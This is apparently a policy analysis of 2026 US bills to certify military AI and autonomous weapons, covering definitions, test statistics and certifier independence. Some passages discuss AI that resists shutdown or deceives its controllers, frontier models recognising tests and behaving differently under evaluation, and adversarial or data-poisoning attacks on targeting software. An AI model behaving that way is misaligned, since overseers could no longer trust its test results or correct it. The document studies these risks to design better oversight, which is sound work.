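The Coons-Reed version of the missile-defense exemption is looser than the others. Gillibrand's version requires "local defense", meaning defense of a defined area or a valuable physical asset for a defined period, and the Pentagon's directive has a similar limit. Coons and Reed would exempt any supervised weapon that attacks materiel "to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks", wherever the weapon is. The maker of System A could market the drone as a defense against massed armor. Tanks are materiel, and an armored assault might count as a saturation attack.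 The word "intercept" suggests something more like an incoming missile, but a program office that wanted to avoid review could still argue that the drone is exempt. Adding "for local defense" would mostly remove that argument.

A more serious problem is the exemption for "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". System B is not a weapon, but it produces its target lists automatically, and the bill defines autonomy to include a capability that makes an action "automatic". A program office could therefore call System B an autonomous system that is not a weapon and skip the review. It could do the same with the logistics model.

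There are two good arguments against reading the bill to exempt all AI that is not a weapon system. First, the sentence that introduces the exemptions limits them to "categories of autonomous weapon systems", so an exemption for systems that are not weapons, read literally, exempts nothing. Second, the bill repeatedly applies its review to "artificial intelligence capability". Exempting everything that is not a weapon would leave those words with almost no effect, and courts generally avoid reading a statute that way. But the bill never defines "artificial intelligence capability", and the heading of the review refers to "supporting" capabilities, which might mean only AI that serves an autonomous weapon.

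I suspect the drafters did not intend any of this. The same phrase appears in Directive 3000.09, where it limits a policy that covers only weapons. Coons and Reed extended the review beyond weapons but kept the phrase. A drafter could delete it or exempt only systems that do not nominate, select or engage targets. Just Security describes the Senate committee's section 1647, which grew out of this bill, as covering military AI used in targeting. That would include System B, unless the committee also kept the exemption.

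### Whether to cover targeting software

The 2026 air campaign against Iran shows how fast the military can now choose targets. The United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, according to Just Security. That was ten times as many as it could process before it had Palantir's Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI software platform. The pace averaged one target every 86 seconds, but reviewers work in parallel, so fifty teams sharing the work evenly would have had 72 minutes per target. Planners may also have examined many of the targets before the war began.

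The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer gave another figure in a sworn declaration, submitted in June in a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI. The officer said that a government version of xAI's chatbot, Grok, contributed to work in Maven to deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours", or about one target every three minutes. I give this number more weight than the first because an official gave it under oath, but it counts munitions deployed rather than targets selected, and it doesn't show how much Grok contributed.

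Those who want certification to cover decision-support systems worry that human approval becomes a formality when decisions are made quickly. Americans for Responsible Innovation told Congress in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that "no human operator should be reduced to rubber-stamping a machine's recommendations". People tend to defer to a machine even when other evidence contradicts it, a habit known as automation bias. Just Security cites reports that operators of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, often treated its recommendations as if a person had already made the decision.

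The software can also make errors that testing would reveal. In early trials, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. These results are weak evidence about the current version, but they show that a change in weather can sharply reduce a recognition model's accuracy. A certifier could check for that before a unit relied on the software.

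Scale makes such errors worse. Suppose System B nominated 1,000 targets a day, 2% were wrong, and officers caught half of the mistakes. Officers would still miss ten wrong targets a day. A single System A drone that misidentifies a vehicle destroys only that vehicle, although a fleet of them would repeat the mistake.

The first argument against coverage is that the officer is legally responsible for the strike and can refuse it, whereas nobody can refuse a strike by System A once its link has failed. Certification could also delay improvements that would save lives. If a new version of System B were better at recognizing hospitals, staff would have to keep using the old version until the new one was certified. AI is also now used throughout military planning, often where the danger is small. Just Security, which favors stronger safeguards, gives the example of an analyst who uses AI to sort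 satellite images and then verifies the results, a use it says adds few risks.

Certification might also miss the real cause of a disaster. When targeting in Iran was fastest, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab. No public account attributes the strike to an AI error. The Pentagon has not publicly completed its investigation, but the latest reporting suggests that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. Certifying the software would not have prevented that. The monitoring group Airwars counted 17,000 targets of American and Israeli strikes over 40 days and called that "near unprecedented", but Just Security cautions that nobody can definitively attribute the pace to AI.

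Much of this disagreement depends on whether the officer's approval is an independent check. System B is less dangerous than System A if officers reliably reject bad nominations. If they approve nearly everything, System B is choosing the targets, and a law that covered only autonomous weapons would require certification for the drone but not for the software that directs a whole campaign. The Iran figures are not enough to tell which is true, because they do not include the number of reviewers, the time each one took or the share of proposals they rejected. That uncertainty seems to me a reason to cover software that nominates specific targets, since Congress would learn from testing whether the officer's approval is an independent check. It is a much weaker reason to cover the weather forecast or the logistics model.

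### Definitions that are too wide

Gillibrand's bill contains the clearest example of an accidentally broad certification requirement. It bans autonomous weapons but lists exceptions, and every weapon on that list would need the Secretary's certification. The list includes semi-autonomous weapons, which the ban would not have covered anyway. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes "fire and forget" homing munitions and does not require any AI, so a literal reading would make the Secretary certify anti-tank missiles that soldiers have carried for decades. Responsible Statecraft reported that the bill would not restrict semi-autonomous systems. Gillibrand may well have intended that, but the text does restrict them. Deleting the exception for semi-autonomous weapons would fix the problem.

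Kelly's bill has a milder version of the same fault. Its definition does not mention AI either, and it has no exemption for mines, so a sea mine that recognizes the sound of a particular kind of ship could need a certificate. Even if each review is quick, a definition this broad would delay reviews of new software because the certifier's staff would spend their time on old weapons.

Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina proposed a definition based on how a system behaves rather than on any connection to weapons. Her *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), offered to the House defense bill in June, would deny Pentagon funds to any advanced AI system that does certain things without human authorization, one of which is to "resist shutdown, evade oversight mechanisms, or materially deceive those responsible for its control". The ban would apply "regardless of whether such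 resistance or evasion is successful". This clause is sensible because a failed attempt during testing is enough warning to act on without waiting for a successful one.

The ban also applies to any advanced system that "could through reasonably foreseeable use or modification" behave this way. If researchers retrained a model until it disabled its own off switch, they would show that such a modification is possible. The Pentagon might then have to stop using every copy of the original model. It also could not buy a copy to study the problem, because the ban covers procurement and development and has no exception for research.

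Foushee also included a more careful route, in which the Secretary would set criteria and a testing protocol for deciding whether a system poses "an unacceptable risk to human control", and the developer could respond. This process would cover systems that have demonstrated a capability to resist shutdown. But the broader ban needs no decision by the Secretary, so it could make the process pointless. Both provisions would have a use if the broader ban were limited to behavior that testers have seen in the version the military plans to field.

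Her amendment is also too narrow. A system counts as "advanced" if its developer used more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train it, or if it scores above thresholds the Secretary sets on certain benchmarks. The amount of computation used in training reflects how general a model is much more closely than whether it can kill someone. OpenAI's GPT-3 exceeded the computing threshold in 2020, so nearly any current chatbot would qualify, but the small image-recognition model inside System A probably would not.

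### Definitions that are easy to avoid

The simplest way for a contractor to keep System A away from a certifier would be to add an "approve" button. If the drone showed each vehicle to an operator, who had three seconds to press the button, a person would be selecting every target and the drone would be semi-autonomous. It would then fall outside Kelly's certification rule, even if operators approved every vehicle they saw. The drone would have become a small version of System B, which is another reason to write one definition that covers both.

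The contractor could also deliver System A with its autonomous mode switched off. Gillibrand's ban, like the Pentagon's directive, classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous according to how the military intends it to work, so a promise to use the drone only against targets an operator has picked might be enough to exempt it. Kelly's word "capable" works better here because the software can still choose targets by itself when somebody turns the mode on.

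The contractor could also split the drone in two. An unarmed scout would find and choose the vehicles, then send their coordinates to a missile that flies to them. The Coons-Reed bill exempts "unarmed platforms", and the missile doesn't select targets, so the pair could escape certification even though together they do exactly what System A does. A definition can prevent this by covering any combination of systems that selects and engages targets, which is close to CSIS's proposal to treat the whole kill chain as one weapon.

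General-purpose models create a different kind of gap, which exists even if nobody tries to exploit it. The House provision covers systems "intended" to support decisions about force. A company that sells a chatbot such as Grok can truthfully say it is meant for office work, even after a military staff has connected it to Maven. A definition should depend on how the military uses the software, regardless of what the seller intended.

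The Pentagon can also change a definition itself if the law allows it. An amendment from Representative Tom Barrett of Michigan would limit the Pentagon's use of AI but takes its definition of an autonomous weapon from Directive 3000.09 "or any successor regulation". The Secretary could therefore remove System A from the law's coverage by rewriting the directive. Foushee prevents this by using the directive's definitions "as in effect on the date of the enactment".

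A workable definition would probably have two parts. One would cover any weapon, or combination of systems, that can in any mode select and engage targets without further human input. The other would cover any software the military uses to identify, nominate or rank specific targets for attack. Systems A and B would need certificates, but the logistics model would not. The ship's missile defense would need one unless Congress exempted it by name, which it could do for models already in service.

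Some cases will still be doubtful, and under the current directive the organization that owns a weapon is the first to decide whether it needs review. Congress could require each military department to give the certifier a list, classified if necessary, of the AI systems the department has judged to be outside the definition. The certifier could then challenge a judgment before the system reached a unit.

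## Deciding what a system must prove

A law that requires a certificate must also define what counts as passing. Just Security found that the 2026 proposals call for testing but give little guidance on what a successful test should demonstrate. The four bills below all contain test criteria, but none sets a maximum failure rate, a minimum number of trials or a required level of confidence.

| Bill | What someone must show | Systems covered |
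|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | Errors no more likely than those of trained people doing the same job | Only weapons for which the Secretary waives the ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment |
| Kelly | Secure, safe and reliable operation by the Pentagon's own standards, after an attack by an independent red team | Weapons that can select and engage targets without human supervision |
| Schiff | Expected performance against an adaptive enemy and among civilians who behave realistically | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend or engage targets |
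| Coons and Reed | A sound design before prototyping, then working safeguards, training and monitoring before fielding | Autonomous weapons and "artificial intelligence capabilities", with ten exemptions |

### Gaps in the four standards

Slotkin's bill is the only one of the four that compares the machine with a person. It allows a waiver only if the chance of a result the commander did not intend does not exceed "the documented error rate of trained human operators" working under equivalent conditions. If officials decide that a weapon already leaves room for appropriate human judgment, they do not have to make the comparison.

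The Secretary would also have to send Congress test results with every waiver, including waivers for formal development, when there is no finished weapon to test. Limiting this requirement to waivers for fielding would solve that. A harder problem is that the Slotkin bill measures errors mainly against what the commander intended. If a commander relies on an old map and orders a strike on a building that is now a school, a hit on that building still matches the commander's intent.

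Kelly's bill would give the operational test director 18 months to publish standards for testing AI in weapons, with benchmarks for reliability, robustness, security and the performance of people and machines together. The certificate would depend on the department's reliability standards. A director could treat the new benchmarks as part of those standards, but the bill does not require it. The certificate rule would take effect immediately, so the director might certify weapons for up to 18 months before the benchmarks existed.

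Schiff's bill has the most demanding test conditions, but the three officials who approve a weapon would still decide for themselves whether its outcomes are "sufficiently accurate". Schiff would also make the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer turn the department's ethical principles into "concrete, testable requirements", which would give testers something to check when a principle calls for AI to be "traceable" or "governable".

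Coons and Reed would require the research under secretary to confirm, before prototyping, that plans exist to test the system to a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". This is sensible because a lethal drone needs stronger proof than a radar jammer. Their list for the fielding decision covers safeguards, training, legal review and monitoring, but it omits test results, which Directive 3000.09 and Schiff's bill both include. Adding them would stop the under secretary from verifying a weapon that had tested badly.

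### What a clean record can show

Suppose the certifier wants 95% confidence that System A, the attack drone, fails in fewer than 1% of engagements. If testers see no failures, they need to run enough trials that a drone with a 1% failure rate would get through them all by luck only 5% of the time. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is 299 trials, rounded up, when p is 1%.

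| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Twenty perfect demonstrations might impress a visiting delegation, but by the same formula they are compatible with a failure rate of almost 14%.

A rule that allows no failures can reject reliable weapons. A drone that fails once in 200 engagements fails half as often as the 1% standard allows, yet it would get through 299 trials without a failure only about 22% of the time. If the certifier allowed one failure in 473 trials, the same drone would pass about 32% of the time, with no loss of confidence for the public. Longer tests that allow more failures would pass reliable weapons even more often. The certifier has to set the number of trials and allowed failures before testing starts, because otherwise testers could stop after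 a lucky run or add trials until the average improved.

If each live trial destroyed a drone worth $50,000 (an invented price), 299 trials would cost about $15 million and 2,995 would cost about $150 million. Testers can check the recognition software more cheaply by carrying the drone's camera and computer on another aircraft, and they can run thousands of engagements in a simulator. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) urged the Pentagon to provide common, validated simulation tools to support development. Successes in an unvalidated simulator show only that the drone works in that simulator, so testers would still need enough live flights to check the simulator's predictions.

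### Why civilians belong in the test

The failure rate also depends on what testers count. Suppose System A recognizes 95% of enemy tanks and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for tanks. On a test range with 100 tanks and 100 trucks, it would attack 95 tanks and one truck, so about 1% of its attacks would be wrong. In a district with 100 tanks and 9,900 other vehicles, the same system would attack 95 tanks and 99 other vehicles, so more than half its attacks would be wrong.

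A test range without civilian traffic can make a dangerous weapon look accurate, which is the best argument for Schiff's requirement of "realistic civilian presence, activities, actions, and reactions". Civilians' behavior matters as well as the number of their vehicles, because people flee, hide under trees and drive in convoys when there is shooting nearby. Schiff's bill would also require a review of some otherwise exempt defensive weapons if they would operate over densely populated areas. Those weapons would have to distinguish military targets from civilians "in high-clutter environments".

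A certifier should ask for at least two numbers: the share of real targets the system finds and the number of other objects it attacks per flight. Kelly and Slotkin could both add this requirement to their bills without setting a threshold in the statute.

### Comparing a machine with its operators

Slotkin's comparison is appealing because a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than a soldier seems better than the soldier. Testing whether a weapon meets that standard takes much more data than people might expect. The usual method is to choose a margin, the most by which the certifier will let the weapon's error rate exceed the soldier's, and then run enough trials to rule out a larger difference.

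Assume that human operators are wrong 5% of the time and that the certifier will accept a drone that is at most two percentage points worse. The certifier wants no more than a 5% chance of passing a drone that is a full two points worse (a one-sided 5% test), and an 80% chance of passing one that is exactly as good as the operators (80% power). The number of trials on each side is then:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 1,470

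That means about 1,470 engagements by the drone and another 1,470 by people. A one-point margin would require nearly 5,900 by each. Even the two-point margin is generous, because a rise from 5% to 7% means 40% more mistakes.

Slotkin's text requires that the machine's error rate "not exceed" the operators', with no margin. If the two are equally good, no realistic number of trials can reliably prove that the machine meets this standard, so it has to be better. If its true error rate were 3% and the operators' were 5%, about 1,180 trials on each side would give an 80% chance of showing that it is better. If the rates were 4% and 5%, testers would need about 5,300 on each side. Coons and Reed's exception for weapons that nobody continuously monitors has the same problem, because the Secretary must find such a weapon "safer and more reliable" than supervised alternatives. A drafter who uses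 either phrase should add a margin or a confidence level, or the official making the finding will choose one.

Large differences take far fewer trials to detect. Just Security cites early Maven results of 60% for the software and 84% for human analysts, and about 41 trials on each side would usually be enough to reveal a gap that wide. Even a small test can therefore give evaluators grounds to reject a bad system. The thousands of trials become necessary when a system is nearly good enough.

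Someone also has to collect the data on human performance. Slotkin's bill relies on a "documented" error rate but doesn't assign anyone to document it. Kelly's bill could help, because it would require regular assessments of how well operators identify targets manually. If the examiners recorded the conditions as well as the scores, they would produce much of the baseline that Slotkin's bill needs.

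The baseline could fall if operators who let software find their targets lose practice. A machine could then meet the standard because the operators had become worse. The U.S. Senate's *Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness WARP Act* (2026), from Kelly and Republican Tom Cotton of Arkansas, would have the Pentagon run controlled experiments on this kind of skill loss and plan longer studies. Congress could also avoid the problem by setting the baseline at the performance of operators who still practice without AI.

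### When the trials do not resemble the war

The calculations assume that the trials are independent and that together they represent real use. Both assumptions are hard to meet on a test range. Suppose testers fly 30 trials on each of ten days. Weather, terrain and targets change little within a day, so that day's results tend to be similar. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between trials on the same day, a standard rule from survey sampling implies that the 300 trials provide about as much information as 77 independent ones. If none of them failed, the tests would rule out failure rates above roughly 4%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent trials would support.

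In combat the failures would cluster too. Different soldiers make different mistakes, but every System A drone carries the same software. If that software confuses a type of school bus with a missile launcher, every drone in the district may attack the buses on the same morning. Soldiers and drones with the same 5% average error rate can therefore pose very different risks of disaster.

The Maven tests show why an average can mislead. The software's accuracy fell to 30% in snow. If one trial in 20 took place in snow and accuracy was 60% in the others, the overall figure would be 58.5%, and a reader would hardly notice the problem. The published comparison also omits information that matters for Slotkin's standard. It gives the software's accuracy in snow but not the analysts', who presumably did worse in snow too, and it does not show how often either mistook something else for a tank.

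Those results are now mainly of historical interest. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) later described how Maven's image recognition, trained on data from the Middle East and Afghanistan, was little use for monitoring refugee movements in Ukraine after Russia's invasion. The military needed satellite images of Ukraine to retrain it. The numbers from the 2026 Iran campaign measure how many targets the United States selected and struck, so they are not evidence that Maven has become more accurate.

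Certifiers can deal with known differences by testing each important condition separately. If System A must meet the 1% standard in desert, forest, city, snow and darkness, it must complete 299 trials without a failure in each, or 1,495 in total. That may be too many for a cheap drone. Certifiers could instead limit the certificate to the conditions tested. A commander could then use the drone in the desert but would need a new finding before using it in snow.

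### Testing against an enemy

An enemy looks for conditions in which a weapon fails, and then creates them. ARI describes an experiment in which researchers made an image-recognition system read a stop sign as a speed limit sign by putting tape on it. Such a sign rarely occurs by accident, so ordinary trials would probably miss the weakness. An army that discovered a similar pattern could paint it on all its trucks. An enemy could also corrupt a contractor's training data so that the software misidentifies one kind of vehicle from the start.

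Kelly's red team would look for such weaknesses before an enemy did. Schiff leaves red-teaming to guidance from the chief digital and AI officer, while Coons and Reed require repeated cyber testing and tests against "adaptive adversaries."

A red team's results don't measure how often a system will fail in battle. If the team fools System A in eight attempts out of ten, the drone will not necessarily fail 80% of the time, because that depends on whether the enemy finds the same trick. If the team finds nothing, it may have had too little time. The director therefore needs to know how much time the team had and what tools it used, since a month with a copy of the software is a much harder test than an afternoon on the range with a jammer.

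Kelly's bill requires the assessment but does not specify what happens when the red team succeeds. A drafter could require the director to record each successful attack and have the contractor fix the weakness, limit the weapon's use, or explain why an enemy could not exploit it. Automatically failing a weapon after any successful attack would be too strict, since a capable red team can defeat almost any weapon, including crewed ones.

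### Testing System B with its users

System B, the targeting software, nominates targets, but an officer must approve each nomination before the system acts on it. The certifier therefore needs to know both how often the software nominates the wrong target and how often officers approve those mistakes.

A more accurate model can produce worse results. Suppose an early version of System B is wrong in 5% of its target nominations, and officers, who know it is unreliable, catch 80% of the mistakes. Then 1% of all nominations are wrong and pass review. An update cuts the software's error rate to 2%, but the officers become less careful and catch only 40% of the mistakes. Now 1.2% of all nominations are wrong and pass review, although a test of the software alone would show a large improvement.

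Users can also make the opposite mistake of trusting a system too little. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* describes an air-combat project at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which expert test pilots could override an AI pilot and often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. The memo recommends measuring how well people and AI perform together, and cites research that found surprising gaps in performance between people alone, AI alone and the two as a team.

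The Patriot air-defense system is a deadlier example. In the 2003 Iraq war, after a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado jet, the Army ordered its launchers kept on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. Later, a tactical director ordered launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare, and the system automatically engaged another friendly aircraft. According to an analysis that ARI quotes, the director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure. The human step the Army had added did not work with the people and software it had.

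A useful test of System B would compare officers working alone, the software working alone, and officers working with the software at the speed of a real campaign. Testers would plant nominations they know are wrong and count how many the officers reject. Measuring this catch rate takes a lot of data when errors are rare. If 2% of nominations are wrong, 1,000 nominations contain only 20 mistakes, and if officers catch ten of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. Narrowing that range to five points either way takes about 385 mistakes, or more than 19,000 nominations at that 2% rate. Planting extra errors would be quicker, but officers who see many mistakes may become more careful than they would be in war. Testers could reduce this effect by spreading the planted errors over months of exercises.

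Schiff's bill comes close to requiring such a test. Under it, testing "may include" whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject a recommendation. Changing "may" to "shall" would make this mandatory, but the bill covers weapon systems, so a drafter would also have to name targeting software. Just Security proposes also measuring whether the software helps users notice civilians and protected buildings. This seems worth including, because an officer can correct a wrong nomination only if the screen shows some reason to doubt it.

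### The five-second minimum

ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the minimum for a mission if Congress were notified, and defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt. The testing provisions in the four bills contain no such minimum.

The five-second figure comes from research on how quickly people understand a situation. ARI reports that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of what is happening, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. One of its two main sources is a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, who have an easier job than an officer who must decide whether a figure in a blurred video is a soldier. ARI's own account of the Patriot suggests that five seconds is too short, because it concludes that even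 with ten seconds the difference between manual and automatic modes became meaningless. ARI calls five seconds a precondition for oversight and does not claim that it guarantees good decisions.

The rule would restrict System A heavily but System B very little. Unless a commander had a waiver, the drone in System A could not attack after losing its radio link, because no person could use the five seconds. With System B, one officer could spend exactly five seconds on each of 1,000 nominations and finish in 83 minutes.

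A fixed minimum review time is easy to write and check, and it would at least rule out approvals in a fraction of a second. But a certifier who has tested System B with its users can set a better limit. If officers reliably catch planted errors when they have four minutes per target but stop catching them at one minute, the certificate can cap the number of nominations each officer reviews in an hour.

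### Models that recognize tests

Every test result also depends on the system behaving the same way in use as in the test. In 2026, evaluations of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) found that these models can sometimes recognize when they are being tested. The small image-recognition model in System A is unlikely to do this. System B could more plausibly do so if its maker builds it on a general chatbot, as the Pentagon has done by using Grok and Claude in Maven.

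A system can behave better in tests than in use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that met emissions limits in the laboratory because engineers had written software to detect the test and turn the pollution controls fully on. A language model could behave differently under test without anyone intending it. During training, it might learn that exercises contain tidy data and invented place names, and then behave more cautiously when they appear.

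The 299 clean trials make it unlikely that an unreliable system passes by luck, but adding more would not catch a model that acts differently in tests than in combat. Such a model would pass 3,000 trials as easily as 300, and its certificate would accurately describe how it behaves on the test range but possibly not how it behaves in war.

Certifiers can make tests harder to recognize. They can replay data from past operations, with real place names and the usual errors and gaps. They can run System B alongside a working headquarters without letting anyone act on its nominations, then compare its choices with the staff's. They can also insert unannounced checks into live use. If the software makes noticeably more errors in the unannounced checks than in the formal test, the certifier has a reason to withdraw the certificate.

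None of this proves that a model has failed to notice. For software that could cause serious harm, the certifier should also look at protections that work however the model behaves, such as denying the model any direct connection to weapons. Another is an ordinary program that rejects any nominated target that is on a list of protected sites.

### Fixed thresholds and safety cases

A threshold, such as a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, gives everyone the same standard. A contractor can design to it, a court or an inspector general can check whether the weapon met it, and a certifier under pressure can cite it. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the Pentagon lacks standardized, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, and wants the department to set thresholds when it buys models.

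But thresholds cover only what testers can measure, and nobody can run enough trials to measure the chance that System A starts a border incident. Contractors will also raise their test scores in ways that worsen qualities no one is measuring. A single percentage also cannot suit both a mine-hunting robot and an attack drone.

The main alternative is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. For System A, the top claim might be that the drone is acceptably safe for attacking armored vehicles in open desert. Several narrower claims would support it:

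- it attacks the wrong vehicle in fewer than 1% of engagements;
- it stays inside the area its crew has set;
- it stops attacking when its data become unreliable;
- an enemy with a copy of the software could not easily redirect it.

The author would attach evidence to each claim: flight trials for the first, engineering analysis and tests for the next two, and the red team's report for the last. The author would also have to explain why results from a test range in Nevada should hold in another desert. Reviewers then look for the weakest step in the argument. Such an argument suits rare dangers better than a threshold does, because it can rely on a physical limit, such as the drone's fuel, where testing would take thousands of flights.

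Safety cases have a serious weakness because the people who write them usually want the system approved, and a long document can hide guesswork, as happened with Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft. "Acceptably safe" is also as flexible a standard as the "appropriate" human judgment in Directive 3000.09. A law that required only a safety case might add paperwork without stopping the Pentagon from approving systems it already wanted.

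Congress could require both fixed thresholds and a safety case. For each class of system, the certifier would publish a few thresholds before testing began: a maximum failure rate, the confidence required and the conditions the tests must cover. A system that failed any of them would not be certified. The safety case would cover everything else, and the certificate would list the conditions in which its argument holds. ARI's proposed standard "model card" could supply part of the safety case, since it would record the training data, known failure modes and suitable uses. ARI wants the card before the Pentagon awards a contract, which would help in choosing a supplier but is too early for the card to replace tests of the finished system.

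The statute does not need to specify the 1% figure. A number that is strict for a drone in 2026 may be lax in 2030, and committee staff are badly placed to choose one. The statute should instead require the certifier to choose a number before seeing the results and to make it available to Congress. For cases like System B's, it should also require the certifier to include the users in its tests. This leaves much to the certifier's judgment, especially whether a safety case is convincing.

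## Choosing a certifier inside the military

Officials who judge safety cases will sometimes have to reject a weapon that commanders want and a contractor has already built. They can do that more easily if the people who want the weapon cannot fire them, if their office is not trying to get the same technology into use, and if they have enough engineers to check the contractor's claims. Certifiers inside the military have the advantage of existing security clearances, test ranges and colleagues who have used weapons in combat.

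The proposals from Coons and Reed, from Kelly, and from Gillibrand would each assign certification to an existing official. Congress could also create a technical authority, an engineering office that sets safety requirements and has no responsibility for cost or schedule. The Navy uses one for its submarines.

| Candidate | Who appoints and removes it | Does it also promote the technology? | Staff | Can it refuse? |
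|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research under secretary (Coons-Reed) | The President, with Senate consent to the appointment | Yes | Many engineers, mostly working on development | Yes |
| Operational test director (Kelly) | The President, with Senate consent; the President must tell Congress the reasons for a removal | No | 45 authorized civilian posts in January 2026 | Under Kelly's bill, yes; today, mostly no |
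| Senior official (Gillibrand) | The Secretary picks one and can pick another | Depends on the choice | None specified | Yes |
| New technical authority | Congress would decide | No, if the statute forbids it | None until Congress pays for it | Only if the statute says so |

### Officials with other jobs to do

The research under secretary has the clearest conflict of interest. The under secretary is the Pentagon's chief technology officer and, since August 2025, has also supervised the chief digital and AI officer, whose job is to spread AI through the department. In September 2026 the current under secretary, Emil Michael, took on Project Meridian, a study of future warfare. Its directors include Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Palmer Luckey of Anduril, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone ops* (Vincent, 2026). Anduril makes autonomous weapons,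 and the military has already used Musk's Grok chatbot in targeting. Under the Coons-Reed bill, Michael would decide whether such products could go into use, and a working group that supports him would write the safety standards.

Gillibrand's bill lets the Secretary choose the certifier, who could be the acquisition under secretary, the person responsible for buying the system. The bill requires a high-ranking official, who is more likely to be able to argue with a four-star commander. But people of that rank have little time, and the bill provides no staff, so the finding would probably rest on documents that the program office had prepared. The Secretary could also reassign the role if the official kept refusing to certify, which would attract less attention than a dismissal. Congress could fix most of these problems by naming the post in the statute and barring anyone who buys or develops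 the system from serving as certifier.

### What the test director can stop

Congress created the post of operational test director in 1983 because it had lost confidence in how the military tested its own weapons. The M16 rifle had malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun was failing tests. An August letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross recounts this history and notes that the Senate voted 91–5 for the office (Senator Warren's office, 2026). In one of its early cases, the new office supplied evidence on the Sergeant York, but the decision to cancel the gun was Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger's. He canceled it, at a cost of about $1.8 billion, after realistic tests in 1985 showed that it could not adequately protect troops.

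The services still cannot begin operational testing of the largest weapons programs until the director approves the plan in writing. The director later reports to the Secretary and to Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The Pentagon cannot go beyond low-rate production, the limited early run, until the congressional defense committees have that report.

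An unfavorable report does not stop production, however, and the military can field weapons from the early run while testing continues. When the Pentagon approved full production of the F-35 fighter in March 2024, Lockheed Martin had already delivered nearly 1,000 of them. The director can delay a program and embarrass its managers, which is sometimes enough. Kelly's certificate would give the director a veto over cheap drones like System A as well as fighters.

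### The cuts to the test office

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop any work not required by statute and to cut most of its staff. He called that work redundant and said the office slowed weapons delivery, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. In his memorandum, he estimated savings of more than $300 million a year. Warren and Norcross complain that the Pentagon has never produced the analysis behind the decision.

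| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian posts | 126 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025), then 45 (January 2026) |
| Programs under the office's oversight | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) |
| Annual budget | $336.1 million (enacted for 2026) | $112.4 million (requested for 2027) |

The budget figures come from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). Most of the others come from *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. GAO's breakdown of staff by area adds up to only 89 posts before the cut, so the 45 posts in January may not be directly comparable with the 126. Either way, the office has recovered a little since June 2025 but remains far smaller than before the cut.

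The remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, some in fields they did not know. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the reorganization had interrupted the contract of the company that managed it. Hegseth's order also eliminated the deputy director posts, which senior executives had held. Those posts had put the office's civilians "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programs, in GAO's words, and had kept the office's work going when administrations changed.

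GAO concluded that the cuts raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. GAO's report is good evidence that the office has less capacity, but weaker evidence of harm. It relies heavily on accounts from employees, who have an interest in a larger office, and it does not identify a weapon that failed in the field because of the cuts. GAO also found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes.

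Hegseth shrank the office after it decided to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the planned missile defense system, and the timing suggests that he may have been retaliating. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites anonymous sources who said the office's decision was at least part of the reason, though Hegseth gave a different explanation. Even if he was not retaliating, the episode shows that a Secretary can shrink a supposedly independent tester within weeks, without removing its director.

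The office has also become less visible. By the end of July 2026, the Pentagon had removed links to the office's unclassified annual reports from the official website. The department called this "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture", according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that reposted the documents. Warren and Norcross argue that the law requires a releasable version whenever the report is restricted. A certifier that cannot publish even a summary of its reasons would find it harder to resist pressure, because nobody outside would know what it had refused or why.

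### Whether Kelly's plan could still work

Kelly's bill gives this office a large new job but no money or staff for it. The office already oversees few of the programs most likely to produce weapons like System A. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reported that in February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of the roughly 110 programs on the "middle tier" path, a fast route for prototypes and quick fielding. Some of the office's staff worry that the services choose this route partly to avoid the office's tests.

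Suppose the military wanted to field 40 new autonomous weapons in a year, and each then received four significant software updates. If a first review took one person a year and a retest after each update took one person a month, the office would need about 53 people for certification alone, more than its entire authorized civilian staff in January. These workload figures are invented, and the director could save some work by sharing evidence between similar drones, but such efficiencies would not free enough staff to oversee ships and aircraft as well.

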